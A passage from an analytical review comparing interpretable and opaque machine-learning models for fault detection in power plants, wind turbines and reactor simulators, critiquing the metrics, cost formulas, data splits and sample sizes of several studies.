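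Hourly SCADA data mostly favours simple models. Its columns already record quantities that engineers understand. The fault labels are few and their dates uncertain, and a warm bearing may or may not be followed by a failure. Theory would therefore predict a small gap in accuracy between boosted trees and a well-made small model, at least for classifying faults directly.

It is less clear whether to expect a trade-off in systems that learn to predict a sensor's normal readings and raise an alarm on the residual. Every healthy row of data is a training example for them, and Gück and colleagues' 89 years of ten-minute records come to about 4.7 million rows, however few faults they contain. A gearbox's temperature may also depend in a complicated way on wind, load, weather and the previous hour's operation, so a network could well predict it better than a short formula. Better predictions might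 not catch more faults, though, because a fault that raises the temperature by 15°F stands out against either prediction.

Raw vibration data, by contrast, suit a convolutional network better than a logistic regression. If one of the half-second gearbox recordings described earlier starts a thousandth of a second later, each of its 20,000 numbers moves 40 places, though the gearbox is in the same condition. A logistic regression that gives each position its own weight is very unlikely to cope with this shift, whereas a convolutional network applies the same small filters all along the signal. The complicated relation between input and fault also favours the network, as do the nearly noise-free labels from test rigs, where researchers damage the gears themselves.

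An engineer can do the same work by hand. A gear with 20 teeth on a shaft turning 25 times a second meshes 500 times a second, and a damaged tooth disturbs the vibration once per turn, which adds vibration at 475 and 525 cycles a second. The engineer can compute the strength of the vibration at these three frequencies and pass the three numbers to a simple model. The 45 frequency measures from Salem's pumps are features of this kind. A fair test of the trade-off would compare a network on the raw signal with a simple model on an expert's features, because giving both the raw signal handicaps the simple model.

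Features can only lose information, however. If the engineer did not anticipate some kind of damage, the three numbers may contain no trace of it, while a network trained on the full signal might still detect the damage. Rudin replies that an interpretable model might also find any pattern strong enough for a black box to use, but concedes that this depends on the builder's skill. Information can also be lost before anyone chooses a model. An hourly average covers 90,000 turns of that shaft and removes the disturbance, so no network can recover it.

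Images, such as photographs of turbine blades, are even harder to reduce to a few meaningful numbers. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that networks that base their predictions on comparisons with known cases matched the accuracy of unconstrained ones. An inspector could check such a comparison between a suspected crack and earlier examples, but not the many calculations the network used to measure their similarity.

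### From recall to faults repaired

Some accuracy gaps between interpretable and opaque models may remain despite every effort to close them. *Stop comparing spells*, an article on medical models, describes an invented case in which a model with five readable variables detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one with hundreds of variables detects 85%. The article first responds that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That response does not help a hospital or power station that has made the investment and still finds a gap.

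Even then, recall is not what the plant ultimately wants. An alarm prevents a breakdown only if someone acts on it, so the quantity that matters is

share of faults caught = recall × share of true alarms acted on

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque model has 97% recall and staff act on 70% of its true alarms. A simpler model has 92% recall, and staff act on 90% of its true alarms because they can see the reasons for them.

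| | Recall | True alarms acted on | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 97% | 70% | 68% |
| Simpler model | 92% | 90% | 83% |

The simpler model catches 15 more faults in every hundred, although it flags five fewer. The two models would catch the same number if staff acted on only 74% of the simpler model's true alarms. But if post-hoc explanations led staff to act on 90% of the opaque model's true alarms too, that model would catch 87% of faults and be the better choice, provided the explanations did not mislead staff about what to repair.

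The 90% figure is an assumption, and it would take data to show whether explanations raise the share of true alarms that staff act on. Explanations could lower that share if the reasons given for a correct alarm look implausible to an experienced operator. They could also make staff more willing to act on false alarms, which would add maintenance costs that the calculation leaves out.

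## Comparisons on records from working plants

In theory, a small readable model should be nearly as accurate as boosted trees or a neural network on hourly plant data. The most direct test of this on real equipment comes from the Salem nuclear plant. Studies at a neighbouring nuclear plant and several wind farms provide further evidence, though they cover different faults and score their models differently.

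### Six model types on one pump fault

Walker and colleagues tested the trade-off on waterbox fouling, the build-up of river debris in the condenser. They chose this fault because it had occurred many times. Each hourly reading had seven inputs, taken from routine pump and condenser measurements, the week of the year and the age of the equipment. The inputs did not include vibration because the vibration sensors were too new.

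The comparison covered six types of model, including three from earlier sections, which were boosted trees, a single decision tree and a neural network. The fourth was a ridge classifier, a linear model that adds up weighted inputs much as logistic regression does. Nearest neighbours gives a new reading the label of the most similar past readings. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent.

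A random split of the readings would put neighbouring hours of the same blockage in both the training and test data, and a model could score well by recognising that blockage. Walker and colleagues therefore also held out whole groups of pumps. Salem's twelve pumps form six pairs, and in the main version each model trained on five pairs and was tested on the sixth. For every model type, an automated search tried 1,000 combinations of settings, such as the depth of a tree or the number of layers in a network. The table gives the median recall, first with equal numbers of healthy and fouled readings and then with more healthy ones.

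| Model | 1 healthy per fouled | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Linear model | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

With balanced data, the decision tree matched the two opaque models. Its one-point lead is too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign that being readable made it perform worse. The linear model, which is also readable, did clearly worse, possibly because of how it handled the week of the year. If the week was entered as a plain number, a linear model could only give it an effect that rises or falls steadily from January to December, whereas a tree can single out the summer.

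The balanced result held up when the models had less training data. When trained on a single pair of pumps and tested on the other five, the tree had a median recall of 0.95, the network and boosted trees had 0.94, and naive Bayes had the highest at 0.97. Larger neural networks did no better than smaller ones on unseen pumps. Such close scores from such different methods are to be expected if the Rashomon set is large.

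The trees were also probably small enough to read. A tree could split a branch only if the branch held a minimum share of the readings, which the search drew from a range of 10% to 50%. This rules out the large number of tiny branches that makes many trees unreadable.

### Why the decision tree collapsed

The right-hand column looks like strong evidence for opaque models. With five healthy readings for each fouled one, the median decision tree detected none of the fouling, while the network and the boosted trees detected about four-fifths of it.

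A tree labels each final branch by majority vote, which can produce this result without any change in what the tree has learned. In an invented example, one question separates off a branch containing 90% of the fouled readings and 20% of the healthy ones. With 1,000 readings of each kind, the branch holds 900 fouled and 200 healthy readings, so the tree labels it fouled and recall is 90%. If the number of healthy readings rises to 5,000, the branch holds 1,000 healthy readings and the same 900 fouled ones, so the tree labels it healthy and recall falls to zero.

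A tree allowed more splits could divide that branch again, but the minimum branch size in the search would often have prevented this, since only one reading in six was fouled. The score of 0.00 is therefore probably due more to the settings than to decision trees themselves. An engineer could also count each fouled reading five times during training, which would restore the original vote. Neural networks and boosted trees performed better without such adjustments, which is a practical advantage for a plant that has nobody to make them.

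Restoring the vote does not make the tree good, because it would still flag 20% of all healthy hours in the invented example. Walker and colleagues say they chose recall to reduce false alarms, but recall doesn't count false alarms. A model that called every reading fouled would score 1.00 and beat all six. The tree's 0.98 and the network's 0.97 may therefore have come with very different numbers of false alarms.

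This would matter a great deal in service, because a plant can choose the balance of its training data but not the balance of the readings the model receives in operation. Twelve pumps logging hourly from 2009 to 2020 would produce about a million readings, of which Walker and colleagues labelled some 46,000 as fouled. Most of the rest are presumably healthy or from pumps that were switched off, so the real ratio is probably well above five to one.

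Using the median is another weakness, because a plant installs one tuned model rather than the middle one of a thousand. A method with a median recall of 0.88 could have a best setting as good as any other method's. The median also depends on the range of settings that the researchers allowed, as the tree's results show. The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places imply, because many of the 14,113 fouled readings in the six groups are consecutive hours of the same blockage. The score for nearest neighbours rose from 0.81 to 0.91 and then fell to 0.71 as healthy readings were added, which looks more like scatter than an effect of the balance between healthy and fouled readings.

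The test suggests that, for this fault, a readable decision tree can find about as much fouling as an opaque model. Walker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the body of their report, where they call simple and complex models comparable on balanced, well-processed data. Their executive summary contradicts this, describing the trade-off between explainability and accuracy as "inherent" and giving decision trees as an example of the least accurate methods.

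The group's next report, *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024), doesn't settle the matter. Its software lets the user choose among several trained models, and two kinds of voting were added to make it more robust. In hard voting each model casts one vote for a diagnosis, and in soft voting the software averages the models' probabilities. Voting makes the combined diagnosis harder to trace, but operators who run a small decision tree beside a neural network can see when the two disagree.

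### The same fault in another year

Salem's owner also runs the neighbouring Hope Creek nuclear plant, where debris sometimes blocks the screens in front of the circulating pumps. In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, Ifeanyi and Coble (2025) compared three methods that learn only from healthy data. The simplest, principal component analysis, finds a limited set of weighted combinations of the sensors that account for 95% of the variation in healthy readings, and raises an alarm when these combinations reproduce new readings poorly. The second was an autoencoder, and the third, a deep embedding, uses a network to map healthy samples close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of a fault.

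Each sample covered ten days of hourly data from 69 signals. The 2014 data had 7 faulty and 23 healthy samples, and the 2018 data had 4 faulty and 18 healthy ones. All three methods did very well within either year. When Ifeanyi and Coble mixed the two years, the linear method misclassified one faulty and one healthy sample, while the networks misclassified none.

The methods' results diverged when models built on one year's data were applied to the other's. Readings could differ between the years even in the same season, as one pump's winding temperatures did. The linear method did worst. The autoencoder recognised most healthy samples but did poorly on faulty ones. The deep embedding classified every sample correctly, but only after the researchers adjusted its alarm threshold.

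This is the best evidence from a nuclear plant that a deep network can be accurate enough to justify its opacity, but it is weak. A plant starting a new year would have no labelled faults to adjust the threshold with. If the new year had only four faulty samples, a model with a true recall of 47% would catch all of them about one time in twenty. The study also did not compare the network with an easily readable model, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. It used principal component analysis, which is linear, but nobody can follow it across 240 hours of 69 signals.

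Each faulty sample runs from five days before the maintenance that cleared the screen to five days after it, while the healthy samples come from periods with no reported maintenance. A model could therefore tell them apart by signs of the maintenance itself, such as a pump being stopped and restarted. Half of each faulty sample was also recorded after the maintenance, too late to help give a warning.

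### Scoring models by what they cost

In *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Reducing Wind Turbine Power Converter Failure Downtime*, Moros, Ashton and colleagues (2025) included the cost of acting on false alarms when they scored predictive models. The team, some of whom work for the energy company EDF, studied an offshore wind farm with 27 turbines. A power converter turns the generator's irregular output into current that suits the grid. The farm replaced failed converters 16 times during the four years covered by the SCADA data.

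Moros and colleagues trained eight model designs to predict whether a converter would fail within eight weeks: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, two ordinary neural networks and two InceptionTime networks, which are large convolutional networks for time series. Six designs used six inputs, including wind speed, coolant temperature and tower humidity. The other two, one ordinary network and one InceptionTime network, used twelve, adding differences in current and voltage between the three phases. They trained each design sixteen times, each time holding out one converter replacement for testing.

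They then turned the predictions into decisions. Under one rule, the operator replaces a converter after three consecutive days of "unhealthy" predictions. The expected cost per turbine over n years is

cost = c_p(ny + nzx) + c_c · nx(1 − z)

where x is the number of failures per turbine per year, y the number of unnecessary replacements, and z the share of failures that the model catches in time. A planned replacement costs c_p and a failure in operation c_c. Moros and colleagues set c_p at 1, c_c at 4 and n at 15. A farm that simply waits for converters to fail then has a cost of 10.

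| Model (three-day rule) | Failures caught, of 16 | Unnecessary replacements per turbine per year | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 12 inputs | 9 | 0.00 | 5.78 |
| Neural network, 6 inputs | 8 | 0.00 | 6.25 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| InceptionTime, 12 inputs | 4 | 0.19 | 10.98 |
| InceptionTime, 6 inputs | 3 | 0.19 | 11.45 |
| Decision tree | 13 | 1.78 | 30.58 |
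| Random forest | 12 | 1.77 | 30.94 |
| Boosted trees | 13 | 1.82 | 31.18 |

The best network would cut costs by 42%. The decision tree caught four more failures but saved less, because following its predictions would also mean replacing nearly two healthy converters per turbine every year. The three tree-based models ranked last on savings but would have ranked first on failures caught. The Salem test measured only recall, so it could not have shown this difference.

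The models did not rank in order of readability. Logistic regression came third by never raising an alarm, ahead of two networks with about 500,000 weights each. Boosted trees, as opaque as the networks, finished last, almost level with the single tree. According to the detailed figures in the paper's appendix, boosted trees had an average recall of 29%, and the winning network had 24%, slightly less than the tree. A summary table in the paper gives 56% for boosted trees and 26% for the tree, but it swaps recall and precision for three of the models.

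The same formula can estimate the financial value of explanations, although Moros and colleagues did not use it that way. Over 15 years, the tree's false alarms cost 26.7 per turbine and everything else about 3.9. If staff could use the tree's reasons to dismiss false alarms without ever dismissing a true one, they would have to dismiss 77% of the false alarms before the tree beat doing nothing, and 93% before it matched the best network. Alternatively, a failure would have to cost about 44 times as much as a planned replacement, instead of four times, for the tree to draw level. Readability could not plausibly close that gap unless a better-tuned tree raised far fewer false alarms to begin with.

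It is less certain that the gap is real. Moros and colleagues chose the eight-week window because a neural network distinguished healthy from faulty converters best then, which may have favoured the networks. They also tried ten decision rules and picked the best combination of rule and model on the same 16 failures. The best network caught only one more failure than the runner-up, and detecting nine out of 16 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

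The journal's one referee focused on the costs, saying that false alarms are hard to measure reliably and that it was unclear how the ranking would change with a different rate of failures or false alarms. The referee also called the assumption that the farm misses every failure an extreme baseline, and questioned whether all the models had the same training data. Moros (2025) replied that they had, that the farm does fix converters only when they fail, and that the team had counted false alarms on turbines whose converters had never failed. The team had data from only one wind farm, so it could not test the ranking elsewhere. It withdrew the paper in August 2025 for lack of resources, promising to address the comments in future work, so the 42% figure should be treated as preliminary.

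### Six answers to one company's challenge

The energy company EDP published its data as a challenge. *Enabling Co-Innovation for a Successful Digital Transformation in Wind Energy* (Barber, Lima and colleagues, 2022) describes the six methods submitted, none of which was a deep network. One method could only find past changes in the records, so the final comparison covered the other five and EDP's existing model, on a single turbine.

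The scoring again used money. Take a gearbox, which costs €100,000 to replace and €20,000 to repair. An alarm between two and 60 days before the failure saves

€80,000 × days of warning / 60

A missed gearbox failure costs the full €100,000 and a false alarm a €5,000 inspection. Other components have their own prices.

| Method | How readable it is | Training period | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
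| Accumulated anomaly score | Simple chart, but the score merges many signals | −€56,008 | €4,867 |
| Comparison with neighbouring turbines | Simple idea, complicated calculation | −€176,250 | €10,500 |
| EDP's existing model | Unpublished | −€178,250 | −€20,000 |
| Canonical correlation | Linear, but cannot name the faulty component | −€188,450 | −€38,683 |
| Random forest | 50 trees of two levels, two basic signals and their recent history | −€205,000 | −€24,500 |
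| Linear regression | Weights on inputs that engineers chose | −€251,000 | −€29,500 |

Two methods beat EDP's own method in both periods. The paper's headline saving of up to €120,000 comes from the largest improvement, €122,242, which was in the training period. Participants could see that period's failures when they set their alarm thresholds. In the test period, the best improvement was €30,500, and it depended on one hydraulic unit failure.

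Barber and colleagues' formula charges every missed failure at the replacement price, so a turbine with no prediction tool would also have a negative total. The formula therefore doesn't support their interpretation of a negative total as a loss compared with having no tool. With no tool, the six failures in the training period would come to −€240,000, and every model except the linear regression did better than that. In the test period, having no tool would score −€20,000, the same as EDP's model, which missed the one failure and raised no alarms.

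Linear regression, the most readable method, finished last in training, but this does not necessarily confirm the trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Barber and colleagues report that it did raise alarms before most of the failures, and that the scoring rejected them because they came too early. Under that scoring, an alarm 60 days before a gearbox failure saves €80,000, while one 61 days before counts as both a false alarm and a missed failure, and costs €105,000. No operator would value one day's difference that way. When Barber and colleagues extended the window to 90 days, the method that compares neighbouring turbines gained more than €100,000 in the training period.

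The linear regression came from the energy company Voltalia. It predicts normal sensor readings, and the system raises an alarm if the residual is unusually large on at least three of the past seven days. An earlier version used ensembles of models, but an internal study found that they were not accurate enough to justify the extra computing, since they only slightly outperformed the regression. Theory left open whether normal temperatures depend on operating conditions in ways that only a complex model can capture, but the study suggests that the regression captured most of that dependence at Voltalia.

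Engineers also choose the regression's inputs by hand. An automatic method would probably predict the temperature of one generator winding from that of the winding beside it, since the two temperatures rise and fall together. A fault that overheats both would then go unnoticed, because the prediction would rise along with the measurement. An engineer can see this mistake more easily in a list of inputs and weights than in a network.

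### Better measurements or a bigger model

Moros and colleagues doubted that any model could do much better on their data. Some converter faults develop in millionths of a second, while the farm's SCADA system stores ten-minute averages. They recommended that wind farms take more frequent measurements before anyone works further on the models.

*Remote diagnostics for power converter faults in wind turbines* (Lichtenstein, Hippenstiel and Fischer, 2026) uses measurements from an offshore wind farm in the North Sea. When a fault shuts a converter down, its control system saves about half a second of currents and voltages, sampled 4,500 times a second. The researchers tried to predict from these recordings whether the turbine would be running again within an hour. This diagnosis comes too late to serve as an early warning, but technicians could use it to learn what to expect before they travel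 out to sea.

The initial set had 864 features, nearly all of them summaries of the fast recordings, such as the slope or range of a signal within a short window. Removing constant and duplicate features left 164, and a further selection left 34. A decision tree using all 34 had an F1 score of only about 0.6. (F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.) A tree using the four most influential features reached 0.86, with an accuracy of 89%. With sixteen features, the F1 score was roughly 0.1 lower than with four. Because there were only about 100 fault events, most of the extra features just added coincidental patterns for the model to fit.

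Most of the useful information came from the fast recordings and the converter's own fault codes, while the minute-by-minute operating data contributed little. This matches the expectation that a simple model can do well on a fast signal once someone has turned the signal into good features. The study compared only decision trees and logistic regression, so it is unknown whether a deep network would have done better. The 0.86 may be somewhat too high, because the feature selection used all the events, including those that later served as test cases. The four features are readable mainly to a specialist. For example, one is the entropy, a measure of irregularity, of a current setpoint.

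Begun and Schlickewei (2024) compared studies that forecast wind-turbine failures well in advance and found that the size of the dataset was the main factor in how early the warnings came. The number of days of warning was roughly twice the number of turbine-years in the data, so ten turbine-years would correspond to about 20 days. The studies used different turbines and definitions of failure, so this pattern is not a firm rule, but it suggests that an operator who wants earlier warnings may gain more from pooling records than from changing the type of model.

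### How many faults a fair comparison needs

When two models are tested on the same faults, only the faults that one model predicts correctly and the other doesn't help to show which is better. If the models are equally good, each of these faults is equally likely to favour either one. With five such faults, all five would favour the same model by chance about 6% of the time. With six, this would happen about 3% of the time, so a comparison needs at least six to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

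If an opaque model caught every fault a readable one did, plus another 5% of all faults, a plant would need about 120 independent faults to expect six on which the models disagreed. Moros and colleagues had 16 failures, Ifeanyi and Coble had 11 faulty samples, and the test period of the EDP challenge had a single failure. Gück and colleagues' CARE collection of wind-turbine data is larger, with 44 labelled run-ups to a fault, but a model that caught 35 of them could have a true recall from about 65% to 90%. Records this small can reveal a large difference, such as the tree's many unnecessary converter replacements, but they can't show that two models are equally accurate to within a few percentage points, which a plant would want to know before giving up either accuracy or readability.

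Other researchers can use CARE, which is an advantage over the converter studies. Moros and colleagues and Lichtenstein and colleagues both had to keep their data confidential, so nobody else can check whether a more carefully built tree would have closed the gap at the EDF farm. The CARE score also doesn't depend on the prices of repairs and inspections, which differ between companies and may change which model is best. But this means an operator can't tell from the score whether a model would pay for itself.

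More records would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct errors in the labels. Barber and colleagues point out that once a crew has acted on an alarm, nobody can know how the fault would have developed if they had not. If a technician replaces a worn bearing during a routine visit, the records show no failure, and a model that detected the wear appears to have raised a false alarm. Moros and colleagues dealt with one form of this problem by deleting the data from the eight weeks before each early replacement, which is sensible but also removes cases in which a model might have correctly predicted a fault.

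The comparisons also leave out networks trained beforehand on other plants' records, which could in principle make up for a shortage of fault records at the plant itself. Barber and colleagues expected such models to need large amounts of labelled data from the wind industry, and attributed the lack of it to confidentiality and the cost of expert labelling. They also warned that more complex methods might again produce impressive results but gain few users, since many wind-farm operators still rely on rather simple analysis.

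## Comparisons on simulators and test rigs

Working plants have recorded too few faults to show which of two good models is better. A simulator can supply as many as a researcher wants, including kinds that no operator would allow. A nuclear plant may run for its whole life without a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water breaks, so it has no examples of its own for training a model. *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) reports that experimental data are scarce and expensive, and that most developers of reactor diagnosis models use simulations instead. Gas turbines wear in service, but their owners usually repair them before the damage becomes severe.

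Many of the nuclear studies diagnose accidents that have already begun rather than slowly developing faults. They test how well a model recognises a pattern in sensor data, but not how early it would give a warning.

### Reactor accidents

Li and colleagues simulated 356 pipe breaks in the HPR1000, a Chinese pressurised-water reactor. The breaks measured between 0.1 and 35.1 cm across and were in either the hot leg, which carries heated water out of the reactor, or the cold leg, which returns it. The simulator recorded 38 measurements twice a second for 100 seconds, or 7,600 numbers per break. The models were used to identify which leg had broken and estimate the size of the break. The researchers added noise to the data to imitate interference and blanked out stretches of it to imitate failed instruments.

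They compared two designs. In the end-to-end design, a neural network diagnoses the accident directly from the disturbed data. In the two-step design, an autoencoder first learns to turn disturbed data back into clean data. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, compresses the data from each accident into 128 numbers, and a smaller model makes the diagnosis from those numbers.

| Design | Model | F1 for the leg | Error in break size (cm) |
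|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Boosted trees | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Two-step | Small neural network | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Two-step | Support vector machine | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Two-step | Random forest | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| End-to-end | Convolutional network with the team's own design | 0.66 | 2.95 |
| End-to-end | Ordinary convolutional network | 0.66 | 3.26 |
| End-to-end | Ordinary neural network | 0.60 | 3.62 |

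The paper's abstract reports that the two-step design has an advantage of 41.8% in naming the leg and 80.8% in estimating the size. These figures closely match the relative changes between the two groups' averages. The average F1 score rises from 0.64 to 0.90, a gain of 27 percentage points, or about 42% of the starting value. The average size error falls by about 81%, from 3.28 to 0.63 cm. Neither percentage measures how many more accidents the two-step design diagnosed correctly.

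The simple models in the table rely on an encoder that is a deep network, with four transformer blocks (the building block of large language models) followed by recurrent layers. The encoder does most of the processing, so the table does not show that simple models outperform deep ones. The simple models receive 128 numbers that have no names or units, so an engineer could not follow even a short decision tree built on them.

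The test was also easy, because Li and colleagues trained the models on all 356 accidents and tested them on the same 356 with fresh noise. They argued that no test input had appeared in training, but a model could still do well by matching an input to an accident in its training data. Holding out accidents at random would only partly fix this, because the simulated break sizes were about 0.2 cm apart, so nearly every withheld break would have a close neighbour in the training data. Withholding a whole range of sizes, such as 9 to 12 cm, would be a harder test.

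Najar and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, used data from PCTRAN, a reactor simulator that runs on a personal computer. Their neural networks used ten measurements to classify a coolant loss as small, medium or large and to predict the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. They used 70% of the 44,639 readings for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. One network classified 96.98% of the training readings and 96.96% of the test readings correctly, and passed its classification to a second network that predicted the temperature. Another network made both predictions at once and classified 93.83% of the training readings and 93.90% of the test readings correctly. Najar and Wang preferred this combined network despite its lower accuracy because it was smaller and faster.

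Such close agreement between training and test scores can mean that a model generalises well, or that the test readings closely resembled the training readings. The simulated breaks ranged from 1% to 100% in size, and if they rose in steps of one percentage point, all 44,639 readings came from 100 simulated accidents. The study did not compare its model with a readable one, although a small decision tree might well have separated the three categories of break size. *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents* (Najar and Wang, 2026) later compared several classifiers on concentrations of radioactive substances, and random forests, which are also opaque, did well.

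*Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025) included readable models in a test on a live research reactor, but the test concerned cyber events, not equipment faults. A single decision tree and a random forest both reached an F1 score of 100% on combined reactor and network data, while logistic regression, naive Bayes and a support vector machine scored between 60% and 80%. At Salem too, a tree performed about as well as the opaque models on balanced data, and a linear model did worse. Because the tree and the forest both scored 100% in the reactor test, its results don't show whether the forest would have done better on harder cases.

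### Readable by design

Instead of choosing between a small tree and a large network, researchers can restrict a powerful method so that its result stays readable. An additive model gives every sensor its own curve and adds up their values, along with a few terms that depend on two sensors together:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + the sum of a few pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a starting value and x₁, x₂ and so on are the sensor readings. The model converts the score z to a probability as in logistic regression, which is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

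*InterpretML* (2019) introduced a version called the explainable boosting machine. It builds its curves from many small decision trees, as boosted trees do, but each tree uses only one sensor, and training cycles through the sensors in turn. All the trees for stator temperature therefore add up to a single stepped curve, which an engineer can inspect. Ordinary boosted trees can't be reduced to one curve per sensor because a single tree combines several sensors.

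An invented example for a pump motor shows how to read the result:

| Term | Reading | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −5.0 |
| Stator temperature | 188°F | +3.2 |
| Motor current | Normal | −0.4 |
| Rise in water temperature | Slightly high | +0.3 |
| Stator and air temperature together | 188°F on a 40°F day | +1.4 |
| Total | | −0.5 |

The probability of a fault is 38%. On a 95°F day the pair term might be −0.8 instead, bringing the total to −2.7 and the probability to 6%. The explanation is faithful because these contributions are the model's own calculation. An engineer can also inspect the whole curve, and might ask why the contribution of the stator temperature dips between 180°F and 183°F when a hotter motor should always be more likely to have a fault. A pair term would also solve the earlier problem of the valve and the flow.

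The readability has limits. Thirteen sensors allow 78 possible pairs and 53 allow 1,378, so the software keeps only the strongest few, and it leaves out effects that involve three sensors. A curve is also only as clear as its input, a limitation that *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) notes in another field. An additive model trained on Li and colleagues' 128 encoded numbers would have 128 curves with no clear physical meaning. Even an accurate curve may make no sense to an expert. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the full model first and then letting experts remove or add terms, while acknowledging that this can reduce accuracy.

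There is little evidence on energy equipment, but it is encouraging. *Explainable Fault Diagnosis of Oil-Immersed Transformers* (2024) applies an additive model with curves and pair terms to the gases dissolved in a power transformer's oil, and reports better results in simulation than the benchmark models. The task suits an additive model because each input is the amount of a known gas. The result is weaker evidence for how such a model would perform on a plant with hundreds of overlapping temperature signals.

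*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. It predicted how many flights simulated aircraft engines, which are gas turbines, had left, using 411 if-then rules and 13 sensor averages per flight. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that a temperature can be partly "high" and partly "medium". The rules estimate the condition of each component, then its damage, then the damage to each of the two shafts, and finally the remaining life.

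The team fitted the condition estimates to the simulator's true values and fixed the rules that convert those estimates to damage, so that "compressor damage" would keep its physical meaning. They adjusted only the later rules to predict remaining life. When they adjusted the damage rules as well, the error on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 to 6.78 flights. In a paired comparison on 11 engines, the difference was 2.14 flights, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.34.

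The team gave up some accuracy for decomposability, Lipton's term for a model whose parts each have their own meaning. Both versions consist of rules, so the trade-off is not between rules and a deep network. The method would be hard to reproduce at a power station, because only a simulator can supply the true efficiency of a compressor after every run. The 11 engines also share one set of modelling assumptions, so the interval does not cover the uncertainty about real engines.

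### Glass boxes with opaque parts

The term "glass-box" can also mean much less. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Fault Classification in the Tennessee Eastman Process*, a 2025 conference paper by Avanashilingam and Velayudhan, presents a classifier for a simulated chemical plant, a long-used benchmark. The simulation has 41 measurements and 12 control settings, and its 20 faults plus normal operation make 21 classes. The baseline applies boosted trees to short windows of the raw signals. The new design splits each signal into a slow trend and a faster oscillation, trains one set of boosted trees on each, and averages their probabilities.

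Accuracy rose from 93.19% to 94.56%. The abstract's average gain of 4.34% covers only the seven classes that improved. The largest gain was 7.81%, for a fault that combines oscillation with slow drift, while results for one fault worsened by 1.79%. Avanashilingam and Velayudhan kept each simulation run wholly in either training or testing, which is sounder than splitting individual readings at random. However, the standard form of their filter finds the trend using both earlier and later readings, so a live system might not get the full benefit.

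Separating the signals into trend and oscillation lets an engineer see whether the evidence is a gradual drift or an unstable control loop. The boosted trees are still opaque and SHAP explains their output afterwards, so the design would usually be classed as a black box with a post-hoc explanation. The comparison includes neither a deep network nor a small tree, so it measures how much splitting the signals helps, but not how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. A deep network in *Explainability* (2021) reached 96.43% on the same simulated plant, but for detecting faults rather than identifying which fault occurred, so the two figures can't be used to rank the methods.

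Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Fault diagnosis of gas turbine based on partly interpretable convolutional neural networks*, made a different part of their system interpretable, the order of its inputs. A convolutional network's filters combine neighbouring values. This suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but the order of columns in a table of turbine measurements is arbitrary, and changing it changes which measurements a filter combines. Zhou and colleagues looked for a better order and used boosted trees to show how the order affected accuracy.

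In simulation, the improved network diagnosed 95.52% of cases correctly, compared with 91.10% for a conventional convolutional network and 94.21% for a recurrent network, which processes readings in sequence. A developer can use the boosted trees to learn why one arrangement of inputs works better than another, but they don't help an operator understand why the network flags a particular compressor, because the network's own calculation remains opaque.

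*Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad, 2021) reviewed 35 studies of explainable fault prediction, including this network, and concluded that explainability did not affect accuracy. The review's method does not support that conclusion. It rated the performance each study reported, even when the study made no comparison with another model, and found no bad results. Researchers seldom publish bad results for their own methods. Measuring the effect of explainability requires comparing versions of a model with and without the restriction, as Henry and colleagues did.

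### How simulated data distort a comparison

Some simulated tasks are so easy that almost any model succeeds. Basnet and Sen (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection and Classification in Power Systems*, tested six model types on simulated short circuits in a small electricity network, and all six exceeded 99% on clean data. For detection, an ordinary neural network scored 99.34% and one whose training penalised violations of Ohm's law scored 99.86%, so the ordinary network made nearly five times as many mistakes. That difference could widen or disappear on harder data, and scores this close to 100% give little indication of which. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which also covers power-system faults, a random forest scored 0.997 and a neural network 0.990, so the deep model does not always score higher, even at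 this level.

Neighbouring samples can have the opposite effect and create a false gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes a dataset of 72,000 observations from nine kinds of reactor event, each simulated under twelve starting conditions. That makes 108 runs of about 667 observations each. If a researcher splits the observations at random, almost every test case has near-copies in the training data.

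A large model can memorise those copies, while a small tree mostly cannot. Suppose both would diagnose 85% of new accidents correctly, but nine in ten test cases are near-copies, of which the large model gets 99% right and the tree 86%. The large model would then score 97.6% on the test and the tree 85.9%, a gap of nearly 12 points that would not appear on new accidents.

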